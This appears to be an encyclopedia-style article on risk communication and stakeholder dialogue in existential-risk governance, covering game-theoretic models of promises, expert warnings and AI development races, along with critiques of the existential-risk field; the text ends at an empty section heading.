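# Communication and stakeholder dialogue in existential-risk governance

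## Existential-risk governance and the roles of communication

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governing such a risk means making and carrying out collective decisions about it, and much of that work is communication. Scientists warn officials, rival governments bargain, companies answer to regulators and to their own staff, and citizens argue about how much danger is worth accepting. Researchers who study this communication ask when it makes joint action against a catastrophe more likely, and when it has no effect or makes matters worse.

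### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", which he applied in 2002 to events that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote of risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, both definitions cover a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, found several definitions in use but none that the field had settled on.

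The US Congress chose a narrower definition of existential risk than Bostrom's. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title (2022), the term means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes a permanent collapse with survivors. An official using the statute and a philosopher using Bostrom's definition can therefore disagree about which events are existential risks before they even discuss probability.

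A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the extreme cases. Some researchers set a minimum death toll, and the thresholds that Sundaram and Mani cite range from 10% to 25% of the world's population. The lower figure would mean about 800 million deaths today, many times the toll of Covid-19. Congress referred to events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, without giving a number.

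### Who governs these risks

Nobody is in charge of all existential risks, and even within one government many offices share the responsibility. US law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with delegates of other officials. The U.S. Code lists these officials in sixteen entries, including the president's national security adviser, the director of the FBI, and the heads of the Geological Survey and NASA. A seventeenth entry adds any other stakeholders the two coordinators consider appropriate.

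Governance between states is patchier. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp found clusters of dedicated rules for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics, though they often doubted that the rules work. They found more gaps than effective policy for catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions. In the *Conclusion* to its 2026 report, the Global Challenges Foundation blamed political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding for limiting what existing bodies, such as the UN Security Council and the environmental treaty regimes, can do.

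Private parties hold much of the remaining power. Companies decide what to build and release, and scientists decide what to study and publish. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body that advises policymakers and regulators, has long argued that, as a result, neither government nor industry can be separately responsible for governing a major risk (IRGC, 2008).

A stakeholder is a person or body that affects a decision about a risk or is affected by it. This definition is broad, so it helps to group stakeholders by role. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide written for organisations that work on existential risk, reproduces one such grouping for climate change. In it, people in flood-prone lowlands and humanity at large bear the risk, industries and consumers generate it, scientists research it, governments arbitrate, and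 journalists inform. These roles overlap, which causes much of the difficulty. Consumers both generate climate risk and bear it. A government that arbitrates over carbon emissions may also generate risk by holding nuclear weapons. An AI company may generate a risk, employ many of the people who research it, and decide for itself, at least at first, how much of it to accept.

The people who study these risks are also concentrated in a few countries. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language academic literature up to 2024 and found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 64.8% of publications, compared with 3.6% for Southern and Southeast Asia, 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. Most of the people who would suffer in a global catastrophe live in places that produce very little of this research.

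### From explaining to exchanging

Risk communication is the exchange of information and views about a risk among those who study it, manage it, cause it or bear it. Early practitioners took a more one-sided approach, based on what scholars now call the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts mainly because it lacks information. Clear explanation would be enough to resolve most disagreement if that assumption were true.

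IRGC's *White Paper on Risk Governance*, first published in 2005, follows the risk scholar William Leiss in describing three phases of risk communication. At first, experts tried to teach the public to think in probabilities. They favoured comparisons, arguing that anyone who accepts a certain number of deaths from one activity ought to accept another activity that kills fewer. Audiences rejected this argument because they also cared about the circumstances in which people take a risk, not just the expected deaths. Experts then turned to persuasion and public relations. Some people gave up unhealthy habits, but the campaigns failed to convince most people that the authorities were handling nuclear plants or food additives properly. After both approaches had disappointed, the third phase introduced two-way communication, in which risk managers were expected to learn from the public as well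 as teach it.

The turning point in the United States was the 1989 report *Improving Risk Communication*, by a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the national academies of science and engineering. The report described risk communication as an "interactive process of exchange of information and opinion". The committee judged communication successful if it raised people's understanding and left them satisfied that they were adequately informed, within the limits of what was known, whereas many communicators had counted a message as successful if the audience came to share their view. By the committee's test, a town that understands the evidence on a waste incinerator and still votes against it has been well served. The committee expected such results because people differ in their interests and values as well as their knowledge. It was more cautious about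 sharing power, noting that openness does not ordinarily entitle outsiders to make an organisation's decisions.

In 1996, a second committee went further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, which moved dialogue from the end of the process, when officials explain a finished assessment, to the beginning, when someone decides what to assess. The committee argued that experts should do accurate science and also choose the right questions to study. The planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows the difference. Government studies costing billions of dollars had persuaded many technical experts that the site might be acceptable. Most Nevadans remained unconvinced, and some of their objections had nothing to do with leaks. They asked why a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site should take other regions' waste, a question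 that more explanation of the leakage studies could not have answered.

The committee's remedy was an "analytic-deliberative process", in which discussion among the interested parties frames the analysis and the results inform the next round of discussion. Deliberation is already part of science, since peer review, as the National Academies pointed out, is a form of it.

IRGC built the same idea into a general procedure, set out in revised form in IRGC (2017). In pre-assessment, the parties settle what the problem is. They then appraise both the technical risk and people's concerns about it. Officials judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable, then choose and carry out measures. Communication accompanies every stage. How many people should take part depends on the risk. Regulators and industry experts are enough for a simple risk. Outside scientists join when causes are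 complex, affected stakeholders when uncertainty is high, and civil society when people disagree about values or what the evidence means. Existential risks tend to combine complexity, uncertainty and disagreement, so the scheme implies the widest possible participation. IRGC also warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which an overly inclusive process ends without a decision.

### Four functions

Dialogue joined explanation among the purposes that communication can serve. IRGC lists four purposes, which it credits to earlier writers. Other lists differ, including one from 1986, which *Food Chemical Risk Analysis* (1997) repeats, that has emergency warnings where later lists have trust.

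One role of communication is to help people understand what the danger is and how large it is. A 1989 National Academies committee criticized a typical attempt, which compared the radon risk in some homes to the 2% risk of dying in a car accident. The comparison gives a rough idea of the size of the risk, but it leaves out harms short of death and states exposure in picocuries per litre, a unit few householders know.

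Some messages aim to change behaviour. According to *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, "inform people about AI risk" is too vague a goal for such messages; a better one would be to inform people in order to move some of them into careers that reduce the risk, because the communicator then knows whom to address and what to ask of them.

*Trust.* The National Academies committee listed contradictory messages from credible sources as one of the things that destroy credibility. In 1984, for example, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said existing limits on the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food were adequate. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking contaminated grain products off the shelves.

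*Participation.* During the AIDS epidemic, activists and clinicians pressed the US Food and Drug Administration to speed up its trials of new drugs. The agency resisted at first. According to the National Academies, once the agency included them in the discussion, it recognized that some of its usual assumptions about acceptable risk did not fit patients with a fatal disease, and it adopted faster procedures for certain cases.

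These roles can conflict. A communicator who pushes hard for a change in behaviour looks like an advocate, and the 1989 committee found that audiences discount sources they see as advocates when the advocacy goes beyond the facts.

### How talk could change the outcome

The four functions do not explain how communication would make a catastrophe less likely. It could plausibly do so in three ways, which call for different kinds of conversation.

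Dialogue can improve decisions by pooling knowledge that each party has and the others lack. The National Academies call this the substantive reason for participation, since relevant wisdom is not confined to specialists and officials. In 1992 and 1993, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency brought interested parties together to negotiate limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The negotiators soon discovered that they knew too little about the quality of the untreated water to set a permanent limit without guessing. They proposed a provisional limit, along with a second rule that required large water suppliers to collect the missing data.

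Dialogue can also assure parties that others will cooperate. A state may be willing to give up a weapon, or a company to slow a dangerous line of research, only if it is confident that its rivals will do the same. Game theorists model this problem as a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each cooperates only if confident that the others will. They ask whether cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs, can create that confidence. Without it, the parties may fail to act even if they agree entirely about the danger. The classic writing on risk communication has little to offer on this point because it developed around regulators who could compel everyone in their territory to comply, and no regulator has that power over the nuclear powers.

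The last route is legitimacy. People who have had a say, or who at least think the procedure is fair, may be more willing to accept a decision's drawbacks and less inclined to undo it later. The National Academies committee argued that governments should have the consent of the governed, and that participation may reduce conflict and build trust. It described a New Jersey plan to drop rabies vaccine from the air to protect raccoons. Officials surveyed residents and held public meetings before the trial, kept people informed during it, and afterwards found broad support for the experiment and for how they had handled public concerns. The case is encouraging, but it had no comparison group, and support was already widespread when the officials first asked.

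Communication that serves one purpose can hinder another. Rival governments often reassure each other best in private, where they do not have to perform for a domestic audience, but an agreement reached in private has a weaker claim to public consent.

### Where ordinary practice breaks down

Existential risks fit poorly with the three assumptions behind most advice on risk communication: that people have experienced the hazard before, that a population lives near it, and that an agency has the authority to decide.

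Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record from which institutions can learn or earn public trust. The National Academies observed that the public leaves airline safety to the experts, and safety in that field has improved fairly continuously over long periods. IRGC holds that institutions can accumulate trust only through performance. But good performance in preventing extinction is hard to recognize. For example, eighty years without a nuclear war are consistent with both skilled management and luck.

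Experts dispute the probabilities too, and more research may not settle the matter soon. The cancer risk of dioxin, a common industrial pollutant, remained in dispute even after an estimated $1 billion of research. The National Academies noted that one form of dioxin ranked among the most carcinogenic chemicals under one assumption about how dose relates to cancer, but was far less dangerous when the same data were interpreted under another. Researchers have no dose-response data for human extinction. A communicator who gives a single figure for its probability hides the disagreement among experts, but explaining that disagreement in full may give the audience a reason to delay action.

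If extinction matters partly because it would prevent all later generations from existing, most stakeholders do not exist yet. They cannot answer surveys, attend hearings or give consent, and the need for consent is part of the case for participation. Living people can speak for them, but no one can check whether they do so faithfully.

Some true information is dangerous to share. The 1989 committee of the National Academies concluded that "openness is the surest policy" and that suppressing relevant information is wrong and, over time, usually ineffective. It was considering hazards such as radon and pesticide residues, where householders are safer when they are better informed. Instructions for making a virus more contagious, by contrast, are an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. IRGC includes the handling of confidential and sensitive information in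 its questions for communicators, but only as one item among many.

### What evidence there can be

Even for everyday hazards, there is little evidence that communication works. Bruine de Bruin (2012) noted in *Risk communication* that organisations often do not evaluate their communication efforts, and that the efforts they do evaluate often turn out to be ineffective. For existential risks, researchers cannot run the decisive test, which would compare worlds where people communicated about the risks with worlds where they did not, so they have to rely on substitutes for that comparison.

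Formal models show exactly when a warning or a promise should change what rational parties do, but the conclusions depend on the payoffs and beliefs that the modeller assumes. In laboratory games, real people face a shared loss, but the loss is a few dollars and the players are seldom rivals outside the experiment. Experiments on messages measure what people think or intend shortly after reading something, which may be only weakly related to what those people or their governments do years later.

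Historical cases involve higher stakes than controlled studies, but they make it harder to isolate the effects of communication. When scientists have warned of an unprecedented danger and no catastrophe followed, it is hard to tell whether the warning averted it or was mistaken. Floods, epidemics and nuclear false alarms show how communication fails under pressure, but people survived these events and could learn from them, which an existential catastrophe might not allow. Talks between rival states have preceded arms treaties, but governments that already want a treaty are also more likely to talk, so the talks may not have caused the treaties. AI companies have only a short record of dealing with employees, outside evaluators and governments, and they control much of what outsiders can see. In minipublics, where citizens chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate, observers can closely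 follow how opinions change, but participants usually have only an advisory role, and governments can ignore them.

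## Formal models of warnings, promises and shared information

A formal model represents a dispute as a few parties, the choices open to each, and numbers for how much each party values every outcome. Game theorists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. To study communication, they let the parties exchange messages before acting and check whether the messages change the result. Promises about one's own plans raise different problems from warnings about the world, so most modellers treat them separately.

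### Promises between rivals

Suppose two states or companies, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

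This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, because a party that abandoned restraint alone would see its payoff drop from 4 to 3, and one that stopped racing alone would see it drop from 2 to 0.

Which outcome the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence A will race, even though both sides know they would do best if both held back. Talk that raised A's confidence from 60% to 70% would change its decision.

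If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each party then does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if it races. Even a party that fully believed its rival's promise would break its own. Talk can help here only if the parties use it to negotiate something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections or penalties. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that many players in experiments with moderate stakes treat the prisoner's dilemma as if it were a stag hunt, apparently because they value cooperating with someone who cooperates. It would be rash to count on the same from a government or a company.

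Fear of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and winning safely is worth 5, but a lone racer may instead cause a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. Once the chance of disaster exceeds 20%, racing alone is worth less than 4 on average, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Racing together also becomes less valuable, but it remains an equilibrium as long as it is worth more than 0. A believable warning can therefore create the conditions in which promises are useful. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang read the AI race as a stag hunt, but a company that thinks it can win safely would see a prisoner's dilemma.

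### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even in a stag hunt, it is not obvious why anyone should believe a promise that is cheap talk and cannot be checked. Suppose A promises to hold back. If A means to keep its word, it wants B to hold back too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. If A secretly plans to race, it still wants B to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. A would make the same promise in both cases, so B learns nothing from it.

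Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "I will hold back" has neither property in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it is self-committing but not self-signaling.

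Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but still suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. They stress that talk changes the speaker's incentives as well as the listener's beliefs, because it changes what the speaker expects the listener to do. Aumann's liar has already decided to race, but in a stag hunt the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. If A expects B to believe the promise and hold back, A gets 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. Lying makes sense only if A thinks the chance that B will hold back is below two-thirds. On this reading, the objection is strongest between rivals who already distrust each other deeply and much weaker between rivals who are merely unsure.

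A promise's credibility also depends on the payoffs. If a racer got 2 whatever B did, it would gain nothing by deceiving B, and B could take its promise more seriously. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested this in the laboratory in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997). Talk moved players towards the better equilibrium, but the size of the effect depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their opponent, which supports Aumann. Agreements are therefore likely to be fragile in arms and technology races, where a party that intends to press on nearly always gains if its rival slows down.

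A third reply applies to rivals who meet repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. Each firm wants the other to comply even if it plans to cheat itself, so the proposal has the same flaw as the hunter's promise. The proposal becomes self-signaling if cheating leads to an outcome sufficiently worse than never having agreed. They add that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that the experimental evidence generally supports this policy.

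Rivals who all want restraint may still favour different limits, and their conflicting proposals can leave them without an agreement. According to Farrell and Rabin, with enough rounds of talk, each side can expect at least what it would get by accepting the other's favourite arrangement, in any plausible equilibrium.

### Why an audience might ignore an honest expert

Listeners usually cannot check an expert's warning of danger for themselves. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this situation in 1982. In their model, the expert knows the truth and wants the audience to believe something a little different. As Farrell and Rabin describe the result, the expert can still convey some information, provided she speaks vaguely and does not want to exaggerate too much.

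Vagueness can make an expert's warnings more credible. Suppose a danger lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the expert always wants the audience to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. She cannot credibly report an exact number. Listeners would subtract the 10 points they expected her to add, so she would add more. But suppose she can say only "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above it. Listeners then take "low" to mean 15 on average and "high" to mean 65. If the true figure is 20, she would like them to believe 30. "Low" leaves them 15 points short of that and "high" would put them 35 points over, so she tells the truth. If she wanted to inflate the danger by 25 points or more, the audience would ignore even this rough distinction.

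In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) apply this reasoning to dangers that many parties cause together. They want to explain why years of climate science have not produced what they regard as sufficient awareness of the risk. The expert in their model wants to maximise the audience's total welfare, and every listener knows this. The problem arises because each listener cares only about their own share of the harm.

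In the quadratic version of their model, *n* equal parties each choose an amount *e* to emit. A party's payoff is

$$e_i - \frac{e_i^2}{2} - \frac{k}{2}\Big(\sum_j e_j\Big)^2$$

The first two terms are the party's private benefit. The last is the damage it suffers from everyone's emissions, and only the expert knows the damage parameter *k*. A self-interested party emits until its marginal benefit, 1 − *e*, equals the marginal harm to itself, *nke*, which gives *e* = 1/(1 + *nk*). The expert counts the harm to all *n* parties, so she wants each to emit *e* = 1/(1 + *n*²*k*).

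With ten parties and *k* = 0.01, each party emits 0.91, while the joint optimum is 0.5 each. If all the parties moved to the optimum together, each one's payoff would triple, from 0.08 to 0.25. If one party cut its emissions to 0.5 alone, its payoff would fall to just below zero. So even perfectly informed listeners would emit too much. To bring their emissions down to 0.5 through communication alone, the expert would have to convince them that *k* is 0.1, ten times its true value.

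Listeners can work this out. Suppose they know that *k* lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If the expert finds the mildest value in that range, she wants them to believe the worst one, and if she finds anything more serious, she wants them to believe something beyond the range. She therefore has reason to send the most alarming message available whatever she has found, so the audience learns nothing from it. Colo and Pommey believe that real scientists mostly report what they know, but in the model this honesty makes no difference, because the audience would discount a true warning just as it would an inflated one.

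They give two conditions, each sufficient for communication to fail completely. Under mild technical assumptions about prior beliefs and the damage function, no message can inform anyone if the listeners' prior average for the damage parameter is at most *n* times its lowest possible value. If listeners in the example think every value from 0.01 to 0.1 equally likely, the average is 0.055, and communication fails with six or more parties. With only two parties, the expert can credibly tell them whether *k* is above or below about 0.018. The second condition needs no technical assumptions and allows some parties to suffer more than others. Communication fails if the parties' total exposure, divided by that of the most exposed party, is at least the ratio of the worst possible damage to the mildest. When all parties are equally exposed, the total divided by the largest is *n*, so in the example,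 where the ratio is ten, this condition is met with ten or more parties.

A large audience, low expected damage and a narrow range of possible damage therefore all reduce the expert's credibility. Colo and Pommey's propositions show that lower expected damage undermines the expert, although they write at one point that more pessimistic prior beliefs do. They conclude that experts may do better with a small group of political decision-makers than with the general public, and that admitting wide uncertainty helps.

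The argument applies only partly to existential risks. Both conditions require the mildest possible damage to be greater than zero, which is reasonable for greenhouse gases, but experts dispute whether some existential risks are real at all. If *k* in the ten-party example could be anything from 0 to 0.1, the expert could credibly say whether it was above or below roughly 0.002. She could convey that the danger was more than negligible, but not how serious it was. People could believe this warning because an expert who found almost no danger would not want to frighten them into giving up a harmless activity.

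### Experts with other values

The expert's values affect how much listeners trust her. Colo and Pommey divide the audience into two equal groups, one more exposed to the damage than the other, and compare three experts: one who cares about everybody, one who cares only about the more exposed group (the "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls), and one who cares only about the less exposed group. If the expert who sides with the less exposed group can send an informative two-level message, so can the one who cares about everybody, and if she can, so can the Rawlsian. They suggest that a climate panel aligned with the Global South would be more credible than one aligned with the Global North, which they think is closer to the existing panel. Applying the result to a real panel is a large extrapolation, because the model assumes everybody knows for certain whose side the expert is on.

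An expert who cares about accuracy but gives any weight to her audience's welfare still cannot make full disclosure credible. By the same logic, listeners could believe an expert who they knew cared only about accuracy. This fits the 1989 National Academies committee's finding that audiences discount sources they see as advocates. Evidence that listeners can check would also make disclosure credible. Colo and Pommey think their assumption that listeners cannot check claims fits climate science best in the late 1980s and early 1990s, before warming was visible to the public.

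Their theory predicts that trust in experts will fall as the number of contributors to a problem rises, even among people who share the experts' politics. This prediction could distinguish the theory from explanations based on inattention or political bias. They cite experiments in which perceived common interests predicted whether audiences followed a speaker's advice. Those results are consistent with the theory but do not test the effect of group size, its most distinctive claim.

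Scientists' messages can also affect how rivals deal with each other. *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts* (Park, 2016) models two countries choosing between progressive and conservative climate policies while a scientist sends public messages. In a stag hunt, where both countries mainly want to match each other, messages from a scientist with conservative leanings make them less likely to choose the progressive policy together. The messages can do this simply by giving each country a reason to doubt the other.

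### Warnings that competitors overhear

A warning backed by proof avoids the credibility problem but may prompt rivals to speed up. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software vulnerabilities, it alerted people who could fix them, but it also told competitors that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publication prompts defenders to act, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its rival. But the rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up, which raises that chance again.

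In Ding's numerical example, the defensive measures cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration adds 4. A warning therefore reduces the risk on balance if it provokes acceleration less than 75% of the time. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival accelerates, so they withhold warnings more often, and the rival learns to infer less from the warnings it sees.

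The size of a reward for reporting can determine whether warnings lower or raise the risk of an accident. At a moderate reward in the example, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings and the probability of an accident falls by 0.02 percentage points. At a high reward, more laboratories report, the rival speeds up every time, and the probability rises by 0.08 percentage points. Adding a confidential channel to the moderate reward reduces the share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up to about 8%. It also lowers the probability of an accident by more than six times as much as the moderate reward alone, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in the model, because a laboratory that benefits only from avoiding the accident will not warn unless the protection outweighs the danger of a faster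 race. This result no longer holds if faster racing endangers outsiders whose losses the laboratory ignores.

### Knowing where rivals stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which openness between rivals can make a disaster more likely. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is just as happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

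Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If both know these figures, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, equal to its lead, because any more would make it worthwhile for the other team to lower its own safety and overtake. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader assumes that it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which reduces the chance of disaster to 10%. But if the second team's capability is 0.4, sharing the figures is safer. The leader then knows that it is far ahead and takes no risk, whereas a leader that knew only its own capability would still run the 10% risk.

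Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row matches the main claim of Armstrong and colleagues, that more information means more danger. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, disclosing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the text but omit it from their abstract. Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. This is hard to turn into advice, since a real laboratory can hardly avoid learning something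 about its own abilities.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck by adding a decisiveness parameter, which sets how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the ranking changes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that value, a team that sees a close rival has less to gain by cutting corners, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

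Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned that this was wrong, in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. The case shows that unverifiable boasting can fuel an arms race, but it is weaker evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical examples to illustrate its predictions.

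Both race models give each side a single choice and no chance to respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both patterns are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

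Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, with a ceiling on the risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because they study a different kind of information. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is continuing to show restraint. An inspector could in principle confirm that everyone had slowed down without publishing who was ahead.

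*The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in which a country that has fallen behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. In some cases, both sides have reason to keep the deal even if no one enforces it.

### What models can and cannot establish

A model can refute a general claim with one worked example. *Racing to the Precipice* refutes the claim that openness between rivals always reduces danger, and the second row of the table gives a counterexample to the claim that openness always increases it. Models also identify the mechanism, so people know what to look for in a real case. A negotiator can ask whether the other side would gain from a promise it meant to break, and a scientist can ask whether her audience thinks she would warn them whatever she had found.

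The 42% chance of disaster and the change of 0.02 percentage points follow from numbers that the modellers, or anyone using their formulas, chose for illustration, so they don't show how large the real effects are. Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI companies or the decisiveness of their race, and modest changes in either can reverse the advice. The payoffs that separate a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma also depend on how likely each party thinks a catastrophe is, and the parties often disagree about that.

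Theory also cannot settle whether people will listen. Every model of cheap talk has an equilibrium in which listeners treat all messages as noise, so speakers have no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin reject this equilibrium as absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but their argument relies on how people ordinarily talk, which is an empirical question. Experimenters can study it by letting players talk before they risk a shared loss, including under threshold uncertainty, when nobody knows how much joint effort is enough.

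## Arguments about who should take part and what should be public

Game theorists begin with a fixed list of players, but in practice people disagree about who should get to decide which risks are worth running, and about how much everyone else should know. These disputes overlap, but some information becomes dangerous once it is public, so a good argument for letting more people decide may not justify telling everyone everything.

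### A small field and its assumptions

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field of existential risk studies is too narrow to be trusted with advice on humanity's survival. Both worked in the field when they circulated a first version in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming, or being replaced by, enhanced "posthuman" beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

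Few people seem to hold all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family to which total utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Nobody has measured how much of the wider population would accept transhumanism, so the claim that this is a fringe outlook is a plausible guess. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to relying on one such view while moral philosophers still disagree.

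These beliefs change the advice. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate that ten quadrillion people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth. On average, the programme would save ten billion lives if we count those future people, which is more than the world's present population, and about 8,000 if we count only people alive now. Both calculations use the same probability, but their results differ more than a millionfold. An official who hears only that the programme is "worth funding" cannot tell which calculation produced the advice.

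Definitions of existential catastrophe can hide value judgments. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but made no major technological progress. The press has repeatedly misreported Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of why extinction would be bad and which futures are worth having.

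Cremer and Kemp also question the empirical assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology from arriving. Ord ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk, yet in their reading he recommends research on making advanced AI safe and leaves out the option of delaying or halting it. Their counterexample is weather warfare. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against such techniques seems to have curtailed further work. One abandoned weapon of doubtful military value is weak evidence about technologies that companies and armies badly want, but it shows that the assumption needs a defence.

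Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the field's advice could do harm. The threat of sudden nuclear war helped to justify giving the US president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might call for ubiquitous surveillance, which an authoritarian government could take over. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments that used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for severity. The history is a fair warning that fear can lead people to accept dangerous powers, but it is less persuasive as a case for democracy, because an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, one of their main examples, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

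Cremer and Kemp argue that the field seeks influence and has won it, for example in a report by the UN Secretary-General and through think-tanks that advise the British government. They therefore reject the defence that scholars only explore ideas and leave the decisions to others. Some of their colleagues have accepted part of the criticism. In the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, researchers who met at a workshop in May 2023 acknowledged that the field lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed, and committed themselves to bringing it about. This would bring in a wider range of experts, but Cremer and Kemp also want people outside the field to help judge which risks are acceptable. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, a response to a letter about an earlier paper of Kemp's, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly insisted that both the assessment and the governance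 of extreme climate risks be legitimate and democratic.

### Fairness and accuracy

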